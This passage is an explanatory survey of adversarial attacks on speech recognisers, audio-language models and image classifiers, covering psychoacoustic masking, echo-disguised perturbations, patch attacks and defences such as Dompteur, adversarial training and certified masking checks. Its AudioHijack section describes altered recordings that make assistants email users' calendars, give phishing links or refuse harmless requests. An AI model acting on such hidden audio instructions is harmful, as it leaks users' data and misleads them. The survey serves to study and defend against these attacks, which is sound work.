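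Feng and colleagues list suspicious-sounding audio as a possible drawback of an attack, but their comparison measures success, refusals and delay, not what people notice. Defence research has a similar focus. *AEGIS* (2026) tests a defence based on a model's internal signals against altered audio, attacks in several languages and conversations between several speakers. It measures how six models respond to the audio but doesn't assess what a bystander would make of it.

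Hiding the sound can matter again when the attacker is a third party who tampers with audio that someone else gives to the model, as in the prompt injection attack of Chen and colleagues. They point out that some AI agents automatically retrieve recordings from web pages and messages. If nobody plays the recording first, the attacker could record the instruction as ordinary speech. In an online meeting with an AI assistant, however, the other participants hear the same audio as the model, so the attacker would need to disguise the instruction.

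## How is an audio perturbation kept below what people notice?

An attacker can hide a perturbation under louder sounds already in the recording. A loud sound makes quieter sounds close to it in pitch or time inaudible, an effect called masking. The perturbation therefore doesn't have to be quiet overall, as long as something louder covers each part of it. Attackers have also shaped perturbations to resemble the echo of a room, which listeners may hear but not find odd.

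### How one sound hides another

Even in silence, people can hear a sound only above a certain level, which is much higher for very low and very high frequencies than for those in between. Other sounds raise this threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 60 dB tone at 1 kHz. While the tone plays, it raises the threshold at nearby frequencies, so a faint sound that people would hear in a quiet room can become inaudible.

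A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds that come just before or after it. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains that hearing takes a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, and that people can miss a quieter sound of the same frequency during that time. The effect is much weaker for sounds that come before the loud one.

MP3 compression relies on the same thresholds. The encoder cuts a recording into short windows, divides each window into frequency bands and estimates how much sound each band could contain without anyone hearing it. It can then discard detail below that level to make the file smaller. Schönherr and colleagues used the MP3 model to add sound where the encoder would remove it.

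### A limit for each moment and frequency

In the standard problem, one number, ε, limits the whole perturbation. A masking attack has a separate limit for every short window of time t and every frequency k:

D(t, k) ≤ H(t, k) for all t and k.

D(t, k) is the perturbation's level at time t and frequency k, and H(t, k) is the masking threshold there, both in decibels. The attacker calculates the thresholds once, from the original recording.

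Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned this limit into a penalty. For each window of the recording, they minimised

(loss for the attacker's transcript) + α · (average over k of max{D(k) − H(k), 0}).

The second term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold and grows with every decibel above it. A larger weight α makes the perturbation harder to hear but the attack less reliable. Qin and colleagues raised α whenever the attack was working and lowered it when the attack kept failing.

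An invented example with three frequency bands shows why a stronger perturbation can be harder to hear.

| Band | Masking threshold | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45 dB | 15 dB | 40 dB |
| Middle | 30 dB | 15 dB | 25 dB |
| High | 10 dB | 15 dB | 5 dB |
| Average excess over the threshold | | 1.7 dB | 0 dB |

Every 10 dB is a tenfold increase in power, so B has about 109 times as much power as A. But a listener could hear A in the high band and should not hear B. An ordinary limit on total energy would allow A and exclude B.

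The thresholds also depend on how loudly someone plays the recording, which the attacker can't control. Both methods assume the loudest part plays at about 95 dB, which is very loud. At a normal volume, more of the perturbation should be too quiet to hear, even in silence.

### A command that nobody transcribed

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, the speech recogniser that CommanderSong also fooled. They knew how the system worked and gave it the altered files without playing them through a loudspeaker. The masking thresholds left little room for a command, so the researchers let the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a set margin.

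The table shows the results for speech recordings after 500 rounds of adjustment. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the command, so it can exceed 100%.

| Margin above the threshold | Word error rate for the hidden command | Average excess over the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
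| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

Even with a margin of zero, the perturbation exceeded the threshold in places, partly because a change at one frequency spills into neighbouring frequencies.

In a further test, the researchers allowed up to 5,000 rounds and counted only perfect transcriptions of the command. The attack's success rate ranged from 91%, for music with a perturbation kept within the masking threshold, to 98%, for speech with a perturbation allowed to exceed the threshold by up to 40 dB.

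Eisenhofer and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later had less success with a masked attack on an unmodified Kaldi. Even when they counted the best result from four settings, it worked on 37 of 50 speech recordings. It worked on only five of 50 birdsong recordings and three of 50 music recordings.

Schönherr and colleagues asked 22 listeners to transcribe 21 recordings each. The listeners wore headphones in a soundproof room and could replay a recording as often as they liked. Their word error rate was 12.59% for the original recordings and 12.61% for the attacked ones. None of the listeners was a native English speaker and the sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which may explain why they made so many mistakes even on the originals.

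None of the listeners transcribed the hidden command. The only words from it in their answers were short, common ones such as "is" and "the", which were also in the original sentences. Some recordings contained only the perturbation, and nobody recognised any speech in those either.

These results show that the command was unintelligible, but a listener can transcribe a sentence perfectly and still hear a hiss behind it. The researchers therefore asked 30 people to rate the sound quality of several versions of a recording from 0 to 100, with the original available for comparison. The versions included an unlabelled copy of the original and an attack made without masking.

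Listeners usually rated the original higher than the masked attacks, and the masked attacks higher than the unmasked one. The birdsong recording was the only one of the nine for which they often rated the masked attacks and the original nearly the same. Masking therefore made the change less noticeable, but people could often still hear it when they compared a masked attack with the original.

The rating test can't measure how often people would miss the change. The researchers excluded three participants for often failing to recognise the original or the unmasked attack. This exclusion rule is sensible for comparing sound quality, but it may remove the people who are easiest to deceive.

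### Listening to one recording or two

Qin and colleagues tested for both imperceptibility and indistinguishability. They attacked Lingvo, another speech recogniser, trying to make it transcribe a full sentence of their choice for each of 1,000 recordings. Every attack succeeded when they gave Lingvo the files directly.

They then recruited 80 people online, asked them to wear headphones and gave each person one of three tasks. They removed three people who got obvious questions wrong. The table compares the masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which keeps the perturbation quiet but does not account for masking.

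| Task | Clean recordings | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Picked the original as more natural than the attack | – | 82% | 66% |
| Called two recordings identical | 85% | 24% | 76% |

In the second task, guessing would give 50%. In the third, the 85% is for pairs in which both recordings really were the same.

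The masked attack was close to imperceptible when people heard it alone. The gap between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, and it was much smaller than the gap for Carlini and Wagner's attack. People who heard both versions did better than chance at telling the attack from the original.

When the researchers simulated playing the recording in 100 rooms, the success rate of the masked attack fell from 100% to zero. In a room, a microphone picks up reflections from the walls along with the direct sound.

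To fix this, Qin and colleagues averaged over many simulated rooms while making the perturbation, as expectation over transformation does for printed patches. This raised the success rate to about 63% without masking and 50% with it. But the perturbation had to be much stronger, and 83% of listeners heard noise in the masked version, compared with 6% for clean recordings. Listeners picked out the original 89% of the time. Qin and colleagues did not test the attack with a real loudspeaker.

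### Stronger but cleaner

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, measured both how strong their perturbations were and what people heard. They used a more detailed model of masking, which accounts for the different ways pure tones and noise-like sounds mask other sounds. Their listeners were 25 colleagues and friends, who used their own headphones or speakers.

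In the table, a lower signal-to-noise ratio means a stronger perturbation.

| Version | Average signal-to-noise ratio | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 82% | 90% |
| Quiet, without masking | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% |
| Masked | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% |
| Masked and made for rooms | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% |

The masked perturbation had about 20% of the recording's power, compared with 0.5% for the unmasked one. Yet people were more than twice as likely to judge the masked version clean, and they ranked its sound quality best among the attacks. Ranking these attacks by signal-to-noise ratio alone would give the wrong order.

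An average loudness figure can make a perturbation seem quieter than it sounds. *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* gives examples that score between −48 and −57 dB on the standard measure but between −25 and −40 dB on a stricter one, which agrees better with listeners' judgments. It also reports that the loudness of the original recording affects how people perceive a perturbation.

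Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants judged recordings with the masked attack not to be clean 64% of the time, whereas Qin and colleagues' participants heard noise in only 23%. Both groups wrongly suspected clean recordings just under 20% of the time, so a greater tendency to suspect any recording does not explain the gap. The two teams attacked different recognisers, which may have required perturbations of different strengths. Qin and colleagues also asked participants about background noise, while Ettenhofer and colleagues' question mentioned artifacts and manipulations as well. Ettenhofer and colleagues' study is small, with two recordings of each kind and 50 judgments behind each percentage in the "judged clean" column.

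Ettenhofer and colleagues also played their attacks through a real loudspeaker in an office, half a metre from the microphone. None of the four versions they tested produced the exact command, although the versions made for rooms had often worked in simulation. They then remade one of the room versions, without masking, using simulated rooms whose echoes lasted about as long as the office's seemed to. The new version succeeded 8.4% of the time.

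### Removing what people cannot hear

Masking is vulnerable because a speech recogniser shouldn't need sound that people can't hear. A defender can therefore delete that sound before the recogniser processes the recording. Schönherr and colleagues had already tried converting their attacked recordings to MP3, which garbled the hidden command but did not restore the original sentence. They predicted that retraining the recogniser on MP3 files would only move the attack into the audible part of the sound.

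Eisenhofer and colleagues tested this idea with Dompteur, a modified version of Kaldi. It deletes everything below the masking threshold, along with frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz, which contribute little to speech. They retrained the recogniser on the filtered sound. The original masked attack then failed every time, because the filter removed the parts of the sound where the command was hidden.

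They next gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. They also made the filter stricter by raising the masking threshold, so that it deleted some sounds people can hear.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, masked attack | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter at the masking threshold | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Filter 6 dB higher | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
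| Filter 12 dB higher | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Filter 14 dB higher | 0 of 50 | – |

An attacker who knew about the filter could still get past it at the ordinary threshold, but needed a perturbation with about 3.4 times as much power relative to the recording, all of it in parts of the sound that people might hear. The paper's headline result, that the filter adds 24.33 dB of noise to attacks, comes from the setting 12 dB above the threshold, where only two attacks worked.

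The stricter settings also made the recogniser somewhat less accurate on ordinary speech. Its word error rate was 5.9% without a filter, 6.1% with the filter at the masking threshold and 7.8% at the strictest setting.

In a listening test with 355 people, participants easily distinguished the attacks on Dompteur from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi. For speech, the version they heard explained about 82% of the variation in their quality ratings.

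### Making the change sound like an echo

If a filter can force the perturbation into the audible range, the attacker can instead make it sound ordinary. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, disguised it as reverberation, the blend of echoes that a room adds to any sound. Reverberation combines a sound with delayed, weaker copies of itself:

y(n) = Σⱼ r(j) · x(n − j),

where x is the original recording, y is the recording with echoes, and r(j) sets the strength of the copy that arrives j samples late. The list of values r describes the room. AdvReverb starts with values measured in a real room and adjusts them separately for each short segment of the recording until the recogniser makes the desired error. A penalty keeps the values close to those of the real room, and the attack blends neighbouring segments so that listeners don't hear clicks between them.

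The researchers tested this attack and three older kinds on 30 volunteers, each of whom heard 96 recordings through a loudspeaker or earphones. The volunteers rated, from 0 to 100, how likely each recording was to be an attack. The researchers reported the equal error rate, which is the share of recordings people misjudge when they wrongly flag clean recordings as often as they miss attacks. A rate of 50% means they are guessing.

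The equal error rate was 6% to 7% for quiet perturbations without masking, 28% for masked ones and 37% for echoes. When the researchers adapted the masked attack to get past Dompteur's filter, the rate fell to 7%, so people could easily tell the attack from clean speech or music. The adapted echo attack was harder to detect, with a rate of 22%.

Unlike the other figures, those for echoes come from a part of the test in which the clean recordings also had echoes, because the researchers wanted to know whether people could tell an attack from natural reverberation. Someone who expects a studio recording without echoes might find any echo suspicious.

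Calculating d′ from their published percentages allows a rough comparison of the three studies. As with images, a d′ of 0 means people can't tell attacks from clean recordings.

| Attack | Qin and colleagues | Ettenhofer and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, without masking | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.0 to 3.1 |
| Masked | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Masked and made for rooms | 2.5 | 2.5 | Not tested |
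| Echo, compared with echoing clean recordings | Not tested | Not tested | 0.7 |

Masking made the attack harder to notice in every study, but only Qin and colleagues' participants performed close to chance. People easily noticed the masked attacks in both studies that adapted them to simulated rooms.

The choice of recording also affects how noticeable a perturbation is. In Chen and colleagues' tests, masked perturbations scored higher for quality in music than in speech, probably because music has fewer quiet pauses. *Hearing Without Noticing?* describes a 2026 attack that selects its music automatically and accounts for where a listener's attention is likely to be, as well as keeping the perturbation small. Its tests covered five commercial speech recognition services and three voice assistants.

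### Hijacking an assistant through someone else's recording

Two of the AdvReverb researchers also worked on AudioHijack, a 2026 attack that hides instructions for audio-language models in recordings. A user gives the model a recording, such as a meeting to transcribe or a song to identify, without knowing that an attacker has altered it. The attacker can't see or change the user's request, but has a copy of the model or of a closely related one. Such access is realistic because many companies publish their models.

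The altered sound makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose, such as a statement that it will look up the user's calendar and email the entries to a certain address. The model then tends to act on those words as if the user had asked it to, even though the sound contains no spoken command. Chen and colleagues made each recording work with 100 different requests and tested it on 100 new ones. They also trained each recording to draw more of the model's attention, the internal weighting that determines how much each part of the input affects the reply.

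The researchers tested 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, and their attacks had average success rates of 79% to 96%. Five kinds, such as refusing a harmless request or giving the user a phishing link, require no tools, and attacks aimed at these succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average. SpeechGPT was much harder to control, with success rates of 15% to 42%. The researchers attribute this to its small vocabulary of sounds, which leaves the attacker fewer ways to alter the input.

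Only three of the models could use tools, and both the lowest and highest averages come from them. The attack made these models run a web search 96% of the time when the chosen reply was already formatted as a tool command. It made them read the user's calendar and then email it 79% of the time. Voxtral-Mini did this only 59% of the time because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email. Those requests could also expose the attack.

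Most tests used 15-second recordings. Altering 15 seconds of a ten-minute recording succeeded 58% of the time in making one model output that it heard nothing, and altering 30 seconds succeeded 89% of the time.

Chen and colleagues then sent altered recordings to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. They used only recordings that had already worked on their own copies of the models.

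| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The attacker had a close copy of the first two agents but not of Voxtral Small, which shares only its audio-processing component with the model used to make the recordings. This difference weakened the phishing link attack most, probably because a link must be exactly right to work. The researchers reported the problem to both companies.

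### Does the altered recording sound ordinary?

AudioHijack uses the same kind of echo as AdvReverb, and Chen and colleagues report excellent sound quality. They compared it with two attacks that add a quiet perturbation, one that limits its L∞ size and one that penalizes its L2 size. The speech quality score, which has a maximum of about 4.5, is a computer's estimate of how people would rate the sound.

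| Attack | Signal-to-noise ratio | Speech quality score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ limit | 9.9 to 14.7 dB | 1.18 |
| L2 penalty | 22.2 to 27.2 dB | 2.23 |
| AudioHijack | 28.6 to 30.1 dB | 3.16 |

The first two rows compare the attack with the original recording, but the last row compares AudioHijack with a copy of the original that had natural echo added. AudioHijack's signal-to-noise ratio of about 30 dB therefore excludes most of what the attack does to the sound. The AdvReverb paper gives both comparisons. Its attacks on speech scored 18.7 to 30.3 dB against an echoing copy but below −4 dB against the original, so the difference from the original had more than 2.5 times the original's power.

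That figure overstates how different the two versions sound, because even a slight delay changes nearly every sample, much as shifting a picture by one pixel changes nearly every value. But the comparison with an echoing copy supports only the claim that the result resembles an ordinary room recording. It doesn't show that the result is indistinguishable from the original, which was the researchers' own standard.

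They did not run a listening test. Their ethics statement says the experiments involved no human subjects, and they invite readers to listen to samples online. The best evidence from people is the AdvReverb test, though its echoes were meant for a different purpose, fooling speech and speaker recognition systems. A listener would probably accept an echo in a recording of an unfamiliar meeting, since many meeting rooms have one, but someone asking an assistant about a favourite song might notice that it sounds different.

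Chen and colleagues left masking out of their comparison because, citing Dompteur, they considered it easy to remove with simple filtering. That is a good reason to expect masking to fail against a defender who uses such a filter, but a weaker reason to ignore it when no filter is in place. Dompteur's results also show that an attacker who knows about the filter can get past its milder settings by adding more noise.

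### Catching the hijacked model

A defence that looks for signs of the attack inside the model doesn't depend on anyone hearing the perturbation. Chen and colleagues tested five defences against AudioHijack.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Warn the model about hidden instructions and show it examples | Success fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour |
| Ask the model whether its reply fits the user's request | Caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary replies |
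| Hide part of the audio from the model and see how much its output changes | Equal error rate of 21% to 36% |
| Distort the audio and see how much the output changes | Little better than guessing |
| Measure how the model divides its attention between the audio and the request | Caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct |

Asking the model to check its own reply worked better when the reply was openly malicious. The check almost never caught replies that refused the request or claimed to hear nothing, because these look like ordinary failures, and a user might miss them for the same reason.

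The detector that measured the model's attention worked best, because the attack has to draw that attention away from the user's request. But most of its alarms would be false in everyday use, where attacks are rare. Assuming half the recordings in the test were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, if one recording in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct.

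An attacker who knows about the detector can also make the recording less noticeable. When Chen and colleagues did this, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points.

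## Does protection against small perturbations also stop visible ones?

Training a model to resist faint noise gives only partial and uneven protection against patches, and sometimes none against other visible changes. But it can force an attacker to make a change large enough for people to see, which helps if someone is watching.

### Training on the worst case

The main defence against small perturbations is adversarial training. For each training picture, an attack searches for the most harmful perturbation within the limit ε, and the model then learns to give the altered picture its correct label. If θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, training chooses θ to minimise the average over all pictures of

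max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε.

Finding the maximum is the attacker's standard problem, and researchers usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent. The model trains only on perturbations within the limit, so its protection depends on the norm and the ε that the defender chose.

In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained copies of one classifier on CIFAR-10 under different L∞ limits and attacked each copy at every limit. The table shows each copy's accuracy under these attacks.

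| Limit in training | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Training at a higher limit lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, so a defender can't just choose a very high one. By Goodfellow's rule for weighing errors, the model trained at 8/255 beats the one trained at 1/255 only if attackers supply more than about 29% of the pictures, assuming they always attack at 8/255.

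Hou and Liu also built a network that takes the expected limit as an extra input. It did slightly better than the best copy at each of the three attack limits in the table and still got 93.9% of unaltered pictures right. But they trained it only on L∞ noise of up to 8/255, so these results don't show how well it would resist patches.

### A line across a digit

In 2018 the leading defence for handwritten digits was a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST with an L∞ limit of 0.3. Many researchers had tried and failed to break it within that limit. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay recognisable. They meant this to represent a harasser who must get a picture past a filter while keeping the victim's face recognisable.

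The attack could change any pixel by any amount, except the pixels that formed the digit and a two-pixel margin around them. It reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%.

A second attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and the attacker tried new lines until the classifier made a mistake. This took a median of six queries and required no knowledge of the model or its training data.

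Both attacks exceeded the perturbation limit ε used to train the defence, so their success does not mean the defence failed at what it was designed to do. Raising ε would not have fixed the problem, because the background changes were so large under every Lp norm that a limit wide enough to allow them would also have allowed pictures of other digits.

MNIST makes the background attack unusually easy because most of each picture is empty. Even so, the best defence of the time had trouble classifying digits with a line through them, which a person could read easily.

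### What carries over to other perturbations

Protection can also fail when the perturbation is small by a different measure. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, under several norms. Their robustness was 12.3 percentage points lower on average across the norms than under L∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm. Models trained under L∞ were consistently least robust under L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. An L1 limit lets an attacker concentrate a large change in a few pixels, somewhat as a patch does.

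Adding one kind of attack to a model's training can help or harm its resistance to others. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), training on striped patterns called Gabor noise improved resistance to several other kinds of perturbation, including norm-limited ones, but training on JPEG compression or on patterns resembling wood grain made models less robust overall.

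The best evidence on visible attacks comes from *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which tested software that finds people in pictures against three attacks. One attack used a patch on the person. The other two used clothing that covered most of the body, one with a repeating pattern and the other resembling camouflage. The paper compared undefended detectors with detectors trained on faint L∞ noise and detectors trained with its own method, also called PBCAT. The table gives average precision, so a higher score means the detector found people more reliably.

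| Detector | Attack | Undefended | Trained on faint noise | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Patch | 37.3 | 56.1 | 77.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | Patterned clothing | 0.2 | 30.5 | 60.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | Camouflage clothing | 0.3 | 39.6 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Patch | 53.9 | 29.9 | 58.0 |
| FCOS | Patterned clothing | 0.0 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| FCOS | Camouflage clothing | 0.1 | 17.7 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Patch | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
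| DN-DETR | Patterned clothing | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| DN-DETR | Camouflage clothing | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

Training on faint noise helped in six of the nine cases, sometimes a great deal, even though none of these attacks stays within a small L∞ limit. But it made FCOS much more vulnerable to the patch and gave DN-DETR no protection against either kind of clothing. Anyone relying on this protection would have to test it on their own detector.

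PBCAT trains a detector on visible and small perturbations together. It places a patch at random on an object, divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half that the detector is most sensitive to. It then adds faint noise of up to 4/255 to the whole image.

The noise was essential. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on ordinary square patches alone, it scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended detector. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8. They suggest that the noise exposes the model to perturbations everywhere in the picture while leaving enough of each object visible to learn from. Training with larger patches did not have the same effect, perhaps because they hide too much of the object.

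### Finding the patch and removing it

A defender can also try to find a patch and neutralise it. Some programs find areas with suspiciously strong patterns and blank them out or smooth them before the picture reaches the model. Others suppress unusual activity inside the model.

Li and colleagues tested ten defences that did not use adversarial training, most of them designed to find or suppress patches, against an attacker who knew which defence was in use. The most successful, Jedi, raised Faster R-CNN's score against the patch from 37.3 to 64.4, while two of the ten lowered it. Against the clothing, the score was no higher than 6 with any defence. Blanking out a pattern that covers most of a person would also remove most of the person, leaving little for the detector to recognise.

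Fainter patches can also get past defences, as Dutta and Zhang's nearly invisible ones did with six. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) had already described successful attacks designed with a defence in mind, which took into account any processing of the picture. It also presented a model trained to have a provable minimum accuracy under attack.

### The two-mask check

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives such a guarantee with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the picture with blank masks and compares the classifier's predictions. The defender sets the largest patch size to guard against, then chooses masks so that any patch of that size lies entirely under at least one of them.

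For example, suppose a patch on a strip of nine pixels can be two pixels wide. Four masks, each three pixels wide, are then enough.

- Mask A covers pixels 1 to 3.
- Mask B covers pixels 3 to 5.
- Mask C covers pixels 5 to 7.
- Mask D covers pixels 7 to 9.

The strip shows a dog. Before any attack, the defender checks that the classifier still labels the picture "dog" under each mask alone and under each pair of masks, which takes ten checks. If all ten labels are correct, the defender certifies the picture.

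An attacker now puts a patch on pixels 4 and 5. Only mask B hides all of it, so the attacker may control the answers under the other three. Suppose the classifier outputs "cat" under A and C, "dog" under B and "fox" under D. The answers differ, so the defence tests each minority answer by adding a second mask.

| First mask | Answer | Answers after adding a second mask | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
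| B | Dog | Dog with A, C and D | Accept "dog" |
| D | Fox | Fox with A and C, but dog with B | Reject "fox" |

The attacker can't do better by choosing other wrong answers. If all four first answers agree, they must be "dog", because B hides the patch. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because adding B changes the answer back to "dog". If no minority answer survives, the defence returns the majority answer. That must also be "dog", because otherwise "dog" would have been a minority answer and would have survived.

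This reasoning holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows. Xiang and colleagues certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a single square patch covering 2% of the image, wherever it is placed. The defended classifier correctly classified 83.9% of unaltered images.

Masking part of a picture can also hide the details needed to classify it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied the check to German road signs, using 36 masks and 666 combinations per picture. With normally trained classifiers, the check certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of the signs. A single mask could cover the digits on a speed limit sign, leaving the classifier unable to distinguish between 30, 50 and 80.

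They then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the same masks, with extra training on masks near the centre. This raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0% for a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. They also attacked the signs with real patches, though these were designed to fool the classifier without the defence. With normal training, the better classifier's accuracy was 76.6% without the defence and 74.6% with the masks. After the new training, its accuracy with the masks was 85.7%.

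### How large a patch can a defence guarantee against?

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) achieves the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, with 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the image and 74.0% for one covering 3%. It needs only one round of masks, placed so that each possible patch is covered by a fixed number of them, k. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, it looks for a label that appears exactly k times.

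The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote always finds the right label. In the strip above, where k is 1, "dog" and "fox" each appear exactly once, and the rule has no way to choose between them. The figures are therefore less well supported than those for the two-mask check.

Lyu and colleagues report 64.9% at 2% for the strongest earlier defence they compare. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) introduced that defence, which combines the two-mask check with better training. The 64.9% is the best of these figures with a proof that covers the final answer.

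These sizes are small compared with some disguised patches. The flower patches of Doan and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to work well, and Dutta and Zhang's main tests used 14%. A patch can therefore be too large for the guarantee to cover if its disguise needs more space or, for a sticker, if the camera moves closer.

The usual guarantee also assumes a single patch, but the stop sign in Eykholt and colleagues' experiment had several stickers. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two leading defences could not certify any 224×224-pixel image against two 48×48-pixel patches, each covering less than 5% of the image.

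The two-mask check certifies a clean picture, but in a system already in use, the camera may deliver one that already contains a patch. The defence can still recover the right label, but it can't certify that label, because the classifier's answer changes when a mask hides the patch. To solve this, MRCert checks combinations of up to four masks. In a test based on 500 ImageNet pictures, the older method certified none of the pictures that a patch had caused the classifier to get wrong. MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of them with a 16×16 patch and 24.8% with a 32×32 patch.

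### Is human notice a defence?

A defence against small perturbations can help people catch attacks by leaving the attacker with changes that are easier to notice. The unrestricted attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested had to fool a classifier trained to resist faint noise, and people noticed all of them. Dompteur's stricter audio filters likewise forced attackers to put hidden commands in sound that listeners could hear.

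Software that looks for attacks may catch different ones. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, compared four attacks that make a classifier label cats as dogs. The attacker could submit pictures and see the classifier's confidence, but not its inner workings. SimBA changes individual pixels, SimBA-DCT adds wave-like patterns, and the Square Attack adds coloured squares. The researchers' own attack, ECLIPSE, blurs its changes and concentrates them where they matter most to a similar classifier.

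The researchers asked 127 people to rate pictures from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very visibly altered). They also trained a separate detector for each attack to recognise the traces that attack left in a picture's frequencies. The detector's score in the table is the chance that it ranks a random attacked picture as more likely to have been attacked than a random clean one, so 0.5 means guessing. The last column shows how many attacks lost little of their effect when the researchers saved the picture as a JPEG.

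| Attack | Rated 0 or 1 by people | Detector's score | Little weakened by JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | 82% | 0.73 | 5% |
| ECLIPSE | 63% | 0.50 | 89% |
| SimBA | 27% | 0.63 | 4% |
| Square Attack | 9% | 0.96 | 27% |

People found SimBA-DCT's changes the hardest to see and rated its pictures much like unaltered ones, but the detector tested against it caught 47% of the attacks without a false alarm. Most people saw SimBA's changes, but its detector did only slightly better than guessing. Both people and software caught the Square Attack. ECLIPSE escaped its detector completely, although people rated its changes clearly visible more than a third of the time.

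People saw images with an L∞ limit of 0.05 (about 13/255), but the detectors were tested on attacks with a limit of 0.1. This difference makes the SimBA result more convincing, because its detector performed poorly even on the stronger perturbation, but it weakens the SimBA-DCT result, because people might also have noticed that attack at 0.1. Each detector also had the advantage of training on examples of the attack it was meant to detect.

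Routine compression would have stopped most of the SimBA-DCT attacks that people failed to notice. ECLIPSE attacks usually survived compression, but they needed a median of 8,125 queries per image. A company that monitors its service might notice those queries before anyone sees the result.

Noticing an attack helps only if the person who notices can act in time. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site might manage with a weaker filter if users can report what it misses. A robot's owner may have only a second or two before an adversarial patch causes damage. If nobody is watching, forcing the attacker to make a visible change does not protect the system by itself.

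An unattended system therefore needs protection against changes that a person would spot immediately. That protection doesn't have to come from the classifier alone. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of the iPhone's face unlock, which also measures the depth of the face. A printed photograph might fool an ordinary camera, but a depth measurement can show that it is flat.

### Why keep norm limits?

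The digit experiment shows that a norm limit poorly describes real attackers, but it is still useful to researchers. A program can immediately check whether a perturbation is within the limit, while testing an attack on people takes time and money. Teams can also compare their defences directly if they use the same images, limit and attack.

Perturbations within a small limit don't change an input's correct label, so researchers can also test a model on perturbed inputs without asking people to label them. Gilmer and colleagues accept that this is useful, although it covers only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures. They find it hard to see how a program could label the rest.

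Exact rules make it easier to show that a defence does not work. By 2018, researchers had found that 18 published defences were weaker than their designers reported. One warning sign is a defence that appears to do better against a stronger attacker. The stronger attacker could always copy the weaker one, so such a result means that the test used a poor attack.

The comparisons are only as reliable as those attacks. Finding the worst perturbation within a limit is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. A model's measured robustness may therefore be too high because nobody has found the best attack.

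Norm limits also help researchers study how models work. They can keep the size of a perturbation fixed and change one other thing at a time, as Veerabadran and colleagues did when they compared perturbations made with different kinds of network.

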